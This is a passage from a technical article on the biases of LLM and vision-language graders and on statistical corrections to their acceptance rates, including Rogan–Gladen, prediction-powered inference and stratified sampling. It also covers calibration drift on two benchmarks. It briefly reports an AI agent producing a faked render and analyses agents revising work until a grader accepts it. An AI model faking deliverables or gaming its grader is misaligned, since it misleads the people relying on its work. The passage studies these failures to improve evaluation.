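| LLaVA-Critic-72B, trained to grade | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

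GPT-5.1's scores fell only a fifth of the way even when it had neither the image nor the question, so it must have based them mostly on how the answer sounded. Low results for a missing question are less worrying because many answers restate the question, so a grader can still check them against the image.

Graders may score unsupported answers highly because they have to give a number. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5 mini decline to grade, it declined 87% of cases with neither an image nor a question and 52% of cases with no question. But it declined only 9% of cases with no image and 4% of cases with the wrong image.

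Telling a grader to inspect the question, image and answer separately before combining the findings helped somewhat. GPT-5 mini's BD rose from 0.11 to 0.37 for a missing image and from 0.18 to 0.40 for a wrong one. However, its BD for a wrong question fell from nearly 1 to 0.85, and its scores became slightly less stable under harmless changes. Ordinary software can do some of these checks more reliably, such as confirming that the image has loaded and isn't blank before grading starts.

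The models in the study are about a year old, and the outputs were written answers. A grader of generated pictures would probably notice if a picture were black. The results are more relevant to graders that read code or an agent's report alongside a screenshot, since they too can reach a verdict from the text alone. To test such a grader, a team can replace the screenshot with a black image and then with a screenshot from another task.

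### When wording outweighs the image

A grader that looks at an image may still accept a false description of it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this perceptual judgment bias in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had a model change a visible detail in correct answers about images, such as a color, a count or a position, while keeping the reasoning plausible. The grader then compared the correct and false answers.

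Park and colleagues also asked the grader directly about the changed detail. This showed whether it had misread the image or had read it correctly and still failed to prefer the true answer.

| Grader | Misread the image | Read it correctly but still misjudged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

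Before training, Flex-Judge could correctly answer a direct question about the image in 60% of the cases it misjudged. A developer might prevent some of these errors by having the grader answer factual questions about the image before it sees any description, then comparing its answers with the description, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

The untrained graders were right more than 80% of the time when the false answer also contained bad reasoning, but their accuracy fell by more than ten points when the only fault was visual. The text accompanying a planted defect should therefore be as polished as the original text, or the grader may catch the defect from the text.

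Park and colleagues trained the grader on about 3,000 examples, each with a correct answer, a visually false one, and one that was both visually false and badly reasoned. The grader received the full reward for ranking the three in that order and a partial reward for coming close. Training cut its errors by about two fifths, but the test used the same kind of planted detail as the training data, so errors that arise naturally may fall by less.

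Agreement with people improved less. The correlation between Flex-Judge's scores and human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.47, and its agreement with people on pairs without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. The visual errors in the training data may not explain much of this gain. In a separate comparison with 10,000 examples, ordinary preference data raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.454, and data with planted visual errors raised it to 0.458. Rewarding the full ranking brought it to 0.476.

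A false caption tests for the same bias in visual deliverables. Suppose a client wants four bedrooms and the floor plan shows three. The team submits the plan once without a caption and once with a caption saying it has four bedrooms. If the grader accepts more such plans with the false caption, it is relying on the text over the drawing. A third version with an accurate caption shows whether adding any caption raises acceptance.

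### Cosmetic changes

Some changes make an image look different without making it a better match for the request. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight vision-language models on 500 generated images. They made superficial changes, such as adjusting the brightness or adding a border, and asked the models how well each image matched its prompt.

Every model gave higher average scores to at least some kinds of altered images. The stronger models' scores usually rose by a few percent, but some rose much more, and a few alterations lowered them. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The alterations also shifted pairwise comparisons, even though Hwang and colleagues averaged over both orders of the images. Asking the grader to reason step by step or to ignore superficial alterations made little difference.

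A team can run this test by re-rendering accepted and rejected outputs with small changes in brightness, margins or image compression. People need to check the altered versions, because a brighter photograph may be better if the client cares about appearance. The repeat gradings also matter here, because scores can change even when the output doesn't. In *MM-JudgeBias*, scores for the same item had an average variance of 0.8 between runs, a standard deviation of nearly one point out of ten.

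Extra words can also bias a grader. Lee and colleagues padded 200 answers with filler and found that the graders they tested were even more susceptible to length than to order. When outputs come with written notes, a team can test for this bias by padding the notes and leaving the visual work unchanged.

### Outputs from the grader's own family

Graders may also favor work by their own model or its relatives, which could explain why OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed less with experts on OpenAI's more capable models. Lee and colleagues compared graders' scores for answers from three models and found that the graders tended to favor their own model's answers. A higher score alone does not prove favoritism, because the work may be better.

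Human verdicts can separate the two explanations. Here is an invented example:

| Outputs from | People accept | Grader accepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's own family | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Other families | 30% | 35% | +5 points |

The grader accepts outputs from its own model family 20 percentage points more often than other outputs. People also accept them 10 points more often, so the estimated favoritism is 10 points. The test needs a large sample. With 200 outputs in each group, and the grader and people disagreeing on a quarter of them, the 95% confidence interval for this estimate is about ±10 points.

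A team that has no human verdicts can have graders from several model families score the same outputs. If each grader rates its own family's outputs higher than the other graders do, quality alone can't explain the pattern.

### Errors, tests and remedies

| Error | Test | Remedy and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favors one position | Swap the order | Average the scores from both orders. Accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points for four of five graders in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*. |
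| Ignores a missing or wrong image | Use a black image, then an unrelated one | Check that the image loaded, and have the grader inspect each input separately. Separate inspection raised GPT-5 mini's BD for a missing image from 0.11 to 0.37 (Lee and colleagues). |
| Misses visible defects | Plant one defect in accepted work | Give the grader more views. Three screenshots worked better than one in *ArtifactsBench*. |
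| Believes false descriptions | Add a false caption | Train on examples with planted visual errors. Errors fell from 23.5% to 14.3% (Park and colleagues). |
| Rewards cosmetic changes | Alter brightness, margins or compression | Render all outputs the same way, though no study here measured the benefit. Warnings in the prompt did little (Hwang and colleagues). |
| Favors its own family | Compare its excess acceptance of its own family's work and of others' | Use a grader from a family that made none of the outputs. Lee and colleagues measured the preference but did not test this remedy. |

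## Correcting a grader's acceptance rate with a human-graded sample

Even a carefully tested grader will accept some bad work and reject some good work. A team that knows how often the grader makes each error can correct the overall acceptance rate, but still won't know which individual verdicts are wrong. In the 240-deliverable example, the grader accepted 18.75% of the work and people accepted 8.3%.

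### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let p be the share of outputs that people would accept, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The grader accepts a share Se of the good outputs and a share 1 − Sp of the bad ones, so its observed acceptance rate q is

q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Multiplying out gives q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p, and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

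*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) introduced this adjustment for medicine, where the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who have the disease.

With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 86.4%, the corrected rate is (0.1875 + 0.8636 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.8636 − 1) = 0.0511 / 0.6136 = 8.3%. This matches the human rate exactly because the error rates come from the same 240 deliverables. The formula is useful for a batch that people have not graded. If the grader accepts 29% of a new batch and its error rates have not changed, people would accept about 25%. The grader's rate rose by 10 points while the true rate rose by almost 17, because the grader's errors multiply any difference in the true rate by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.61.

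The direction of the error depends on the true rate, p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader overstates the rate when p is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp) and understates it when p is above that threshold. For this grader the threshold is 35%, so it can overstate the acceptance rates of weak models and understate those of strong ones.

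Corrections this large occur in practice. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 police incident logs. A simulation that used human reviews to adjust for the model's errors lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is close to zero when the grader barely distinguishes good work from bad, so the result can be almost any number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09, with an interval that included zero, when Mistral Large graded one model's answers to biology questions.

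The correction can also give a negative rate, which happens in the example whenever the grader accepts less than 13.6% of a batch. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. A team that does this should still investigate, because a negative value may mean that the grader's specificity on the new batch is higher than estimated from the calibration set. No formula can recover information that the grader never supplied. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader flagged no defects in a batch of an agent's conversations where people confirmed 23, and the corrected defect rate was still zero or less.

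### Why specificity matters most when acceptance is rare

If the grader's true specificity is three points lower than the estimate, 83.4%, the corrected rate falls from 8.3% to 3.6%. If it is three points higher, the corrected rate rises to 12.6%. Three-point errors in sensitivity have less effect, leaving the corrected rate between 7.9% and 8.8%.

A small error in specificity shifts the corrected rate by (1 − p) / (Se + Sp − 1) times the error, and a small error in sensitivity shifts it by p / (Se + Sp − 1) times the error. At an acceptance rate of 8.3%, an error in specificity therefore has 11 times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity, because there are 11 bad deliverables for every good one and the grader can falsely accept any of them.

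A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in both error rates. With n newly graded outputs, and m₁ human-accepted and m₀ human-rejected outputs in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Lee and colleagues' interval uses this formula with small adjustments for limited samples. In their simulations of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except near the few true rates where the grader's errors cancel out.

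If the example grader accepts 18.75% of 5,000 new outputs, the interval for the corrected rate runs from 0.6% to 16.2%. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, even though that estimate uses 220 deliverables. Running the grader on another 50,000 outputs would hardly narrow the interval.

The human verdicts alone give a better estimate here. If the 240 deliverables are a random sample of the batch, the 20 acceptances give an interval of 5.5% to 12.5%. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction improves on counting human verdicts, assuming unlimited automated grading. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4% when people accept half of the work. By the same formula, both must be at least about 94% when people accept 8.3% and almost 98% when people accept 2.5%.

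*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this condition on questions about images. Eight models each graded the other seven models' multiple-choice answers, and the correction didn't need fewer human verdicts than direct counting in any of the 56 pairings. GPT-5.5, for example, accepted 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of wrong ones. On text questions, the correction needed fewer human verdicts in 6 of the 56 pairings. The questions had answer keys, so these results are only indirect evidence about grading generated images or 3D models, for which no comparable test appears to exist.

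Removing obvious failures before applying the correction can reduce the problem. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for cases that occur in about one in a thousand police crash reports, so even a low false positive rate would produce more false positives than real cases. It corrected the count only within reports that an earlier filter had selected, of which reviewers confirmed 78%.

A team grading 3D models could first reject files that don't open. If this removed 140 of the 240 deliverables, none of them good, the acceptance rate among the remaining 100 would be 20%. A given error in specificity would then shift the overall estimate about a third as much as before. The team would have to measure specificity again on those 100, because subtler failures are harder to catch.

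### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the grader's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. The team has the grader judge every output and people judge a random sample, and then calculates

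estimate = grader's acceptance rate on all outputs + average (human − grader) on the sample

with an acceptance counting as 1 and a rejection as 0. Suppose the grader accepts 20% of a large batch. On a random sample of 240, people accept 8.3% and the grader accepts 18.75%, a difference of −10.4 points. The estimate is 20 − 10.4 = 9.6%. It is unbiased however bad the grader is, since the sample measures the grader's average error directly.

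An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The original method helps when the grader is accurate, but Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, note that with poor predictions it can do worse than the human verdicts alone. Their remedy is to give the grader a weight λ:

estimate = human acceptance rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow people's. With far more ungraded outputs than human verdicts, the calculation for the example is as follows:

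1. The variance of a human verdict is 0.083 × 0.917 = 0.076.
2. The human-minus-grader difference is −1 for the 30 false acceptances, +1 for the 5 wrongful rejections and 0 for the other 205 deliverables. Its mean is −25/240 = −0.104, and its variance is 35/240 − 0.104² = 0.135. Plain PPI is therefore less precise than ignoring the grader.
3. People and the grader both accept 15/240 = 6.25% of deliverables. If their verdicts were unrelated, the figure would be 0.083 × 0.1875 = 1.56%. The covariance is the gap between the two, 0.0469.
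4. The variance of the grader's verdict is 0.1875 × 0.8125 = 0.152, so the best weight is 0.0469 / 0.152 = 0.31.
5. With that weight, the variance falls to 0.0764 − 0.0469² / 0.1523 = 0.062.
6. Since 0.0764 / 0.0620 = 1.23, 100 human verdicts give the same precision as about 123 would without the grader.

For the batch above, the weighted estimate is 8.3 + 0.31 × (20 − 18.75) = 8.7%.

The gain depends on the size of the ungraded batch. If the team has 240 human verdicts and only 1,000 other outputs, each 100 verdicts are worth about 118. It also depends on r, the correlation between the human and automated verdicts. With unlimited ungraded outputs, 100 verdicts are worth 100 / (1 − r²), so doubling their value takes a correlation of 0.71. The counts and rates published for three graders described earlier give these results:

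| Grader | Correlation with people | Value of 100 human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, browser games from source code (*OCTAVE*) | 0.31 | 111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, requirements in images (*UniGenBench++*) | 0.53 | 139 |
| Grader with access to the live machine, desktop tasks (*Agentic Reward Modeling*) | about 0.8 | about 300 |

The first two graders would save a team little of the human work needed to estimate an overall rate, while the third would save about two thirds of it. This is a good reason to improve the grader's evidence before refining the statistics.

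*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples plain PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method improves on PPI with the best weight. The result requires the human-graded outputs to be a random sample of the batch. In the example, the Rogan–Gladen variance per human verdict is about 0.33, more than four times the variance from simply counting human verdicts. The correction uses the human verdicts only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores the acceptance rate among them.

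### What each method assumes

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the human-graded outputs come from a different batch. Suppose a team calibrates the grader on the 240 deliverables and then applies it to newer models whose true acceptance rate is 25%. The grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so it accepts 29%. The three methods give very different answers if the team does not collect new human verdicts:

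| Method | Estimate (true rate 25%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 25.0% |
| Plain PPI | 18.6% |
| Weighted PPI | 11.5% |

Plain PPI subtracts the old average error of 10.4 points, which was larger because the old batch contained more bad work. Weighted PPI does worse because it starts from the old human acceptance rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of correct answers differed between the calibration set and the new batch.

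Rogan–Gladen requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, which is a strong assumption when the graded models change. Fiedler found that using one model's error rates for another can reverse which of the two appears better. PPI requires a random sample from the batch being estimated, with a known chance of selection for every output. Outputs that customers complained about, or that happened to open on the reviewer's computer, are not a random sample.

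All of these methods also require the developer to finalize the grader before comparing it with the calibration verdicts. If a developer keeps rewriting the prompt until the grader does well on the 240 deliverables, its measured specificity will be too high. With a measured specificity of 90% and a true one of 86.4%, the correction would lower the grader's 18.75% acceptance rate to 13.5% instead of 8.3%. Developers should therefore tune the grader on one set of human verdicts and estimate its error rates on another.

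### When the human verdicts are wrong

Correcting the grader's acceptance rate to match human verdicts also carries over the mistakes in those verdicts. Suppose 5% of a batch is truly acceptable, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the acceptable outputs and rejects 95% of the rest. The reviewer then accepts 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25% of the batch. Collecting more verdicts of this quality would estimate the 9.25% more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 5%.

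Suppose the automated grader is perfect and accepts only the 5% of outputs that are truly good. Fewer than half of the outputs the reviewer accepts are truly good, so the grader's measured sensitivity is only 48.6%. Its measured specificity is 99.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then raises the grader's accurate 5% to 9.25%, and PPI does the same on average.

Choi and colleagues show that a team can also apply the correction to the human reviewers. To measure how often ordinary reviewers err, the team needs outputs with trusted verdicts, such as those from senior professionals who discuss each case. In the example, (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) recovers the true 5%. The uncertainty in the reviewers' error rates carries over into the final estimate, and it can be large when acceptances are rare, for the same reason as before.

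More accurate verdicts often improve the estimate more than additional verdicts do. If three reviewers make independent errors at these rates, their majority vote would accept 5.5% of the batch. With 300 votes, a team could have one reviewer judge each of 300 outputs, which gives a typical error of about 4.6 points, mostly from bias. Having three reviewers judge each of 100 outputs reduces the typical error to about 2.4 points.

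Omar and colleagues note that errors shared by people and the grader limit every test based on human verdicts. Neither a majority vote nor the second correction removes these errors, so the trusted verdicts must come from people with better evidence, such as the native file, and not just more experience.

### Choosing which outputs people grade

A team can also use the grader's verdicts to choose the sample. It divides the batch into outputs the grader accepts and outputs it rejects, has people judge a random sample from each group, and averages the two human acceptance rates, weighted by each group's share of the batch. In the example, people accept 33.3% of the outputs the grader accepts and 2.6% of those it rejects, so the estimate is 18.75% × 0.333 + 81.25% × 0.026 = 8.3%.

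If each group's share of the sample matches its share of the batch, the variance per verdict is 0.062, the same as for weighted PPI. The two methods use the same information, but sampling by group doesn't require a weight λ, which can be very inaccurate when estimated from a small sample.

Graders that give scores allow finer groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using text evaluations where every human verdict was already known. In eight comparisons based on human preferences, sampling without regard to score gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling in proportion from ten score groups. When they sampled by score, the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Too many groups can make the results worse. With 100 verdicts on a dataset with four task types, ten score groups per type left 30 of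 the 40 groups with two verdicts each, and five groups per type did better.

Oversampling the outputs the grader accepts improves precision further. People disagree with the grader on two thirds of those outputs, so their verdicts there are hard to predict, while they reject nearly everything the grader rejects. The most precise split makes each group's sample proportional to its share of the batch times the standard deviation of its human verdicts, √(a(1 − a)) for a group with human acceptance rate a:

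- Accepted by the grader: 0.1875 × √(0.333 × 0.667) = 0.088
- Rejected by the grader: 0.8125 × √(0.026 × 0.974) = 0.128

The accepted group should get 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.128) = 41% of the human verdicts, though it is 19% of the batch. This allocation reduces the variance to 0.047, so 100 verdicts give about the same precision as 160 would without it.

The team then has to weight each output by the inverse of its chance of selection in every calculation, to undo the oversampling. Without these weights, the human acceptance rate in this sample is 15%, almost twice the true rate. The grader's sensitivity appears to be 90% instead of 75% and its specificity 68% instead of 86%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula returns a negative acceptance rate.

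Extreme splits are risky when they depend on the grader's confidence. Liu and colleagues describe a question-answering system whose top group of answers scored almost 1, although people approved only 77% of them. Allocating verdicts by those scores cut the group's share from 25 to 5 and raised the error by 72%. A sensible precaution is to choose a split between the proportional and the calculated one, and to always include the rejected group so that the team can learn how much good work the grader rejects.

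### How many human verdicts to collect

For a 95% interval of ±E, a team needs about

n = 3.84 × V / E²

human verdicts, where V is the variance per verdict. For the example grader and an interval of ±3 points, this gives:

| Method | V | Human verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random calibration set | 0.328 | 1,400 |
| Plain PPI | 0.135 | 580 |
| Human verdicts alone | 0.076 | 330 |
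| Weighted PPI, or groups sampled in proportion | 0.062 | 260 |
| Groups with accepted outputs oversampled | 0.047 | 200 |

The rows that use the grader assume it has judged a very large batch. For smaller batches or more complicated designs, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for the calculation.

The team won't know V in advance, but it can estimate V from about 100 initial verdicts. If it also uses those verdicts to decide how to divide the remaining ones between groups, the final interval may contain the true rate less often than intended. In Liu and colleagues' tests of one such procedure, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time.

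The formula is unreliable when a group contains very few human acceptances. In the last row, about 119 of the 200 verdicts would be on outputs the grader rejected, and people would accept only about three of those outputs. Even if they accepted none, the true acceptance rate in that group could be as high as 2.5%, which would add two percentage points to the overall estimate.

The team also needs more verdicts when outputs share a task. If each task has k outputs and their human verdicts have a correlation of c, the team should multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)c. For example, if ten models attempt each floor plan and the correlation is 0.2, the team needs 2.8 times as many verdicts. Drawing each sampled output from a different task usually requires fewer verdicts. Where that isn't possible, the team can use the bootstrap over tasks described earlier. For a Rogan–Gladen estimate, the team should also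 draw new values for sensitivity and specificity in each bootstrap round, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

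## Keeping calibration valid as models improve

All the corrections above rely on human verdicts about a particular set of outputs. Newer models produce outputs with different faults, so a grader's old error rates may not apply to them. Two benchmarks have enough human verdicts to measure the problem. On newer models, the Remote Labor Index's automated grader became too lenient, while GenEval, which grades images using an object detector and rules, became too strict.

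### The Remote Labor Index's automated grader

The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader because human scoring was becoming more expensive. The grader is an agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspects both as a client would, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned a single threshold so that the grader's acceptance rate matched the human acceptance rate on four earlier models combined (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max). In July 2026 it published the grader's results on two newer models.

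| Work from | People accept | Grader accepts | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

People accepted 32 of the 960 deliverables from earlier models, 15 of 240 from GPT-5.5, and 20 of 240 from Opus 4.8. The grader accepted 43 from GPT-5.5 and 45 from Opus 4.8.

As in *UI2App*, opposite errors can cancel in an average. Either of these invented graders would have passed the Center's calibration:

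| | Good work accepted (of 32) | Bad work accepted (of 928) | Acceptance rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 24 | 8 | 3.3% | 16 |
| Grader B | 4 | 28 | 3.3% | 56 |

Counting the errors separately would have distinguished them, though 32 acceptances are too few for a precise estimate. Grader A's sensitivity of 75% would have a 95% interval from 58% to 87%.

The published totals show that the grader's error rates changed. If they had stayed the same, a grader that matched people at 3.3% could have accepted at most 8.33% of Opus 4.8's work, because its acceptance rate can rise no faster than the human rate. It accepted 45 of 240 deliverables. At most 20 of those were good, so it wrongly accepted at least 25 of the 220 bad ones, or 11%. For GPT-5.5, the minimum is 28 of 225, or 12%. The grader accepted only about 32 deliverables in total from the earlier models, so its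 false acceptance rate on them was at most about 3.4%, less than a third of its rate on either newer model.

Correcting with the old error rates would have made the estimate worse. With Grader A's rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula raises it from 18.8% to about 24%, while people accepted 8.33%.

The Center also found that the overestimate persisted when it varied the threshold within a reasonable range. The grader still ranked the models well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the correlation covers these six models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.99. Sorting the models by release date would also have put the two new ones on top.

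### Why the grader became too lenient

The Center attributes the overestimate to agents still being bad at operating professional software, which makes the grader miss defects that a client would find. It gives GPT-5.5's faked bathroom render as an example. This explanation is plausible, but the Center does not report whether its grader accepted that project or how often the grader erred on each type of work. If the explanation is right, the overestimate should be much larger for 3D models than for written reports.

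False acceptances could also rise because failed work is getting closer to acceptable. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of obviously bad deliverables and 30% of near misses. If near misses make up 5% of the bad work, the grader accepts 2.5% of the bad work overall. If they make up 40%, it accepts 12.6%, even though its error rate on each kind hasn't changed.

A third possible explanation is the way the new models produced their work. The Center added a critic, an agent that opened each deliverable's files, took screenshots and checked them against the brief. The working agent then revised the deliverable until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Because the automated grader inspects work in a similar way, these revisions may have fixed the defects that the grader can detect and left the ones it can't. People and the grader could both judge the first drafts as well as the final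 versions, to separate this effect from that of the change of models.

### How later scores were graded

Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8% comes from the benchmark's official procedure, in which experts grade every deliverable by hand, according to Scale AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed higher rates: 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

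The page does not state who or what graded the work and refers readers to a system card for its methods. People most likely graded it, because human grading is the benchmark's standard. But if an automated grader with the July overestimate had produced the 41.3%, people would have accepted only about 14% to 18% of the work. Anyone comparing automation rates should first confirm that people graded the work behind both.

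### GenEval's growing gap

When GenEval came out in 2023, its verdicts matched human judgments on 83% of pictures from a sample of the image sources then available. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight image models released over three years. Three people judged each picture made from GenEval's 553 prompts. They answered separate questions about prompt match and quality, and the comparison used only the majority verdict on prompt match.

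The table shows the percentage of pictures that matched their prompts according to people and to GenEval. The last column gives the score expected from a hypothetical grader that always misjudges 15% of matching pictures and 15% of non-matching pictures.

| Image model | People | GenEval | Fixed 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
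| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

GenEval scored Gemini 17.7 points too low on a benchmark where papers often report improvements of only two or three points. The error also moved Gemini from first place in the human ranking to third in GenEval's. GenEval rejected 24.6% of Gemini's pictures and people rejected 6.9%, so people accepted at least 72% of the pictures GenEval rejected.

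Kamath and colleagues attribute the widening gap to changes in the generated images. GenEval's detector was trained on photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. It labeled a table generated by Bagel as a bench.

But much of the gap would have appeared even if GenEval's error rates had been the same for new pictures as for old ones. The hypothetical grader, which computes 0.15 + 0.70 × the human score, comes within five points of GenEval's score for all eight models. As the Rogan–Gladen formula showed, fixed error rates are enough to understate the scores of strong models, and they could account for about 13 of Gemini's 17.7 points. The 15% was chosen to fit the scores, so this does not prove that the error rates stayed fixed. Separate counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pictures for each image model would show whether they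 did.

The distinction determines whether a team can keep using its old calibration. If the error rates are the same, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works. With error rates of 15%, it raises Gemini's score from 75.4% to 86.3%, still about seven points below the human figure of 93.1%. The correction fails for the Remote Labor Index, whose grader's error rates demonstrably changed.

A grader that is too strict can also hide that a benchmark has become too easy. When Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged that each model's images matched at least 94.8% of them. GenEval gave Gemini 82.1%, so a developer might keep working on counts and colors that people already considered right.

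### What GenEval 2 repairs

*GenEval 2* has 800 harder prompts, each with 3 to 10 requirements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". In its grading method, Soft-TIFA, a vision-language model is given one question per requirement, and each requirement's score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of requirements the picture meets. The geometric mean, which a single low probability pulls down further, is meant to show whether the whole picture is correct.

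Kamath and colleagues measured how often each method scored a correct picture above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. With the same vision-language model, the geometric-mean version of Soft-TIFA did so 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for the original TIFA.

Kamath and colleagues also tested how graders perform on newer image models, using Qwen vision-language models from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each version did well on image models older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. Fixed error rates can't explain this decline, because the measure does not depend on the share of correct pictures. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because it is easier to answer a question about one object in an unfamiliar picture than a question about the whole prompt. They caution that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a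 longer period.

Soft-TIFA's average is also not an acceptance rate. Suppose a picture has seven requirements, and the grading model gives a probability of 0.95 to six of them and 0.10 to the seventh. The geometric mean is 0.69, but people would count the picture as wrong. This helps explain why the geometric mean exceeded the human score for all eight image models. The gap was largest for Gemini, with a geometric mean of 44.6% and a human score of 31.0%.

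### When a system learns from its grader

A grader is harder to keep calibrated when the agent it grades can learn from its verdicts. Suppose people would accept 10% of an agent's drafts, and the grader accepts 75% of those and 10% of the rest. If the agent makes new drafts until the grader accepts one, the grader accepts 100% of the work handed in, but people would accept only 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.09) ≈ 45% of it.

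The work has improved from the first drafts, of which people would have accepted only 10%. But the grader can no longer measure the improvement because it has already accepted every bad deliverable that remains, which makes its specificity on this work zero.

In *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026), such a loop raised one image model's Soft-TIFA score from 34.2% to 71.5%. The loop turns a prompt into a fixed list of requirements and checks each picture against the list, mostly with tools such as object detectors. It then edits the picture or makes a new one, running the image models up to 32 times. Much of the gain is probably real, because the tools check visible things such as the number of cups. But Soft-TIFA, like the loop, checks requirements one at a time, so it may miss some of the same faults. Human verdicts on the first and final pictures would show how much of the gain people notice.

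Training on a critic's feedback can also add things nobody requested. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drew three monkeys when the prompt asked for "four brown monkeys". The critic wrote a better prompt for the model to learn from, but also added a mossy log and sunset lighting. To measure how such habits spread, Li and colleagues told a critic to put a sunset in every revision. In one image model, the share of test pictures with a sunset rose from 2.2% to more than 80% within five rounds of training, while how well the pictures matched their prompts barely improved or got worse.

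A grader that checks only the number and color of the monkeys would not detect this habit. To correct it, Li and colleagues write the critic's description twice, once with four monkeys and once with three, and train only on the difference. The sunset appears in both versions, so it largely cancels out. With this method, the share of sunsets stayed below 4%, and the prompt-match score rose by 11.1 points.

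The choice of critic also affects scores. In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), an image model's Soft-TIFA score rose by 2.6 points after training with GPT-5.6 Luna as the critic but fell by 0.5 points with a Qwen model. Soft-TIFA normally runs on a Qwen model too, so using a critic from the grader's model family does not always inflate the score.

Preferences can't replace acceptance as a check on training either. *AUV-Bench* (2026) reports that some models won nearly 80% of comparisons between user interfaces, while frontier models' absolute aesthetics scores, calibrated to human ratings, were only 2.78 to 3.18 out of 5.

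### Keeping a second grader out of training

A held-out grader is one the system never learns from. In the example of the agent that redrafts until it passes, suppose a second grader has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. It would accept 39.5% of the work handed in, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the true rate of 45%. If it makes the same mistakes as the first grader, it will accept more of the bad work, and the corrected rate will be too high.

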